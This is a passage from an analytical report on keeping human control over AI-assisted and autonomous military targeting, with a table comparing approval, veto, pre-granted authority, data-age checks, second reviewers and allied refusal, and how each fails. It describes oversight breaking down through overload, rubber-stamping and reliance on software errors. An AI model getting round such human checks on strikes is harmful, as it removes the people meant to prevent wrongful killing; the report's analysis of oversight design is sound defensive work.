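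A safer version would separate preferences from limits. A system that loses contact could trade speed against concealment, but could never strike outside its area or add a new type of target. A commander could instruct decision-support software in the same way, for example to search for launchers near a strait and set aside any record more than a year old. The software would then search and plan without further approval, but an officer would still approve each strike.

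Another weakness of the proposal is that nobody has an agreed way to measure whether a machine has understood an order, whereas a commander can ask a human subordinate what the order means to them. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge this and offer an invented case where a test would be more convincing. They also mention a study in which American military cadets preferred teams where people directed machines to teams where machines directed people. Meaningful human command fits that preference in principle, but an officer who approves whatever the software proposes may end up taking direction from it.

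### Matching oversight to the decision window

All three proposals require a force to choose practical arrangements. Each arrangement needs a certain amount of time, the right information and someone with the power to stop the action:

| Arrangement | Suitable window | Time needed | Information needed | Power to stop | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Usually minutes or longer | Enough to check each case and send the order | The evidence, its age and any conflicts | Nothing happens without approval | People approve everything, or a queue forms |
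| Supervision with a veto | Several seconds to minutes | Enough to notice, understand and interrupt | A live picture and warning of the next action | A stop command that works before release | The supervisor is busy, or the link breaks |
| Authority granted in advance | Seconds or less | Hours or days beforehand | Test results, and what else might fall within the limits | An off switch and an expiry time | Something harmless meets the criteria |
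| Data-age check | Hours or longer for old records | Almost none for a recent record, perhaps 30 minutes for an old one | When someone last confirmed what the target is | Software blocks old records until a named officer clears them | Commanders override it, or someone updates the date without a real check |
| Second reviewer | Minutes or longer | About as long as the first review, if both work in parallel | A source the first reviewer did not use | Disagreement halts the strike | Both rely on the same mistake |
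| Allied refusal | Hours or days | Enough for the ally's officers and lawyers to decide | The target file, the weapon and the expected civilian harm | The ally withholds its forces, bases or airspace | The other country strikes alone |

Requiring approval and allowing a veto lead to different mistakes when an officer is overloaded. Suppose the officer is too busy to review 20 of the strikes a system proposes, and one of those 20 is wrong. If each strike needs approval, none of the 20 happens, so the force misses 19 valid targets and avoids one mistake. If strikes go ahead unless the officer vetoes them, all 20 happen, including the mistake. A ship under missile attack may have to accept the risk of a wrong strike, but there is rarely a good reason to accept it when the targets are a list of buildings.

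A veto also loses its value when several decisions arrive together. If a ship's system gives ten seconds' warning before each shot and the officer needs eight seconds to judge one, the officer can judge only one shot when four missiles arrive at once. The other three shots go ahead without any human judgement, even though the officer is formally supervising all four.

Granting authority in advance lets people make the judgement when they have time to think. For the next four hours, a captain might allow the ship's guns and missiles to fire at anything within 20 km that flies towards the ship below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres per second. Airliners do not normally fly that fast so low, but a friendly fighter might, so the captain also has to keep friendly aircraft out of the area.

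Such limits work best when they use things sensors measure directly, such as speed and height. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) contrasts the narrow limits of air defence with proposals to extend autonomous targeting to cities and ground combat. It also warns that nobody can reliably predict how trained AI will behave in conditions unlike its training data. "Fire at anything the software labels hostile" would be a much looser limit than the captain's, because the targets it allows would depend on the software's mistakes.

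For fixed targets, checking the age of the data is probably the easiest safeguard to add. The American rule of reviewing each developed target every three to five years is not enough by itself. If one building in 20 changes its use each year, about 7% of records will be wrong at any given time under a three-year cycle and about 12% under a five-year cycle, even if analysts never miss a review. The situation in Iran was probably worse. A former analyst whom Woodcock and Dorsey cite alleged that only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets there had ever been fully developed.

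A warning is not enough if a hurried commander can dismiss it, as commanders reportedly did before the strike on Minab. The software could block the release of an old target until a named officer records what they checked. The officer should have to answer a specific question, such as whether a recent image shows signs of civilian use, because a new date shows only that somebody opened the file. For a launcher that has just appeared, the relevant check is how long ago it was last seen, which the software can do instantly.

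A second reviewer doubles the labour but adds little delay if both people start together. The commander has to decide beforehand what happens when the reviewers disagree. If the first reviewer can overrule the second, the second cannot stop the strike.

Letting an ally refuse missions is the slowest of these arrangements and the most independent, because the person refusing answers to a different government. In coalition air campaigns, each country usually has an officer, called the red card holder, who can refuse missions for that country's forces. With 1,000 targets a day, a team of three spending ten minutes on each could review only 144 in an eight-hour shift. It could focus on strikes that use its own country's aircraft or bases. The team would also need the original evidence, because a summary from the partner's software could repeat the partner's mistake.

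A country that refuses access often cannot prevent a strike. In 1986, France and Spain closed their airspace to American bombers flying from Britain to Libya, and the bombers flew around both countries and attacked. Losing access can still hamper a longer campaign. Gallego warns that an incident with a hastily fielded system could lead countries to restrict American bases and overflights, and that an enemy might deliberately provoke one for that reason.
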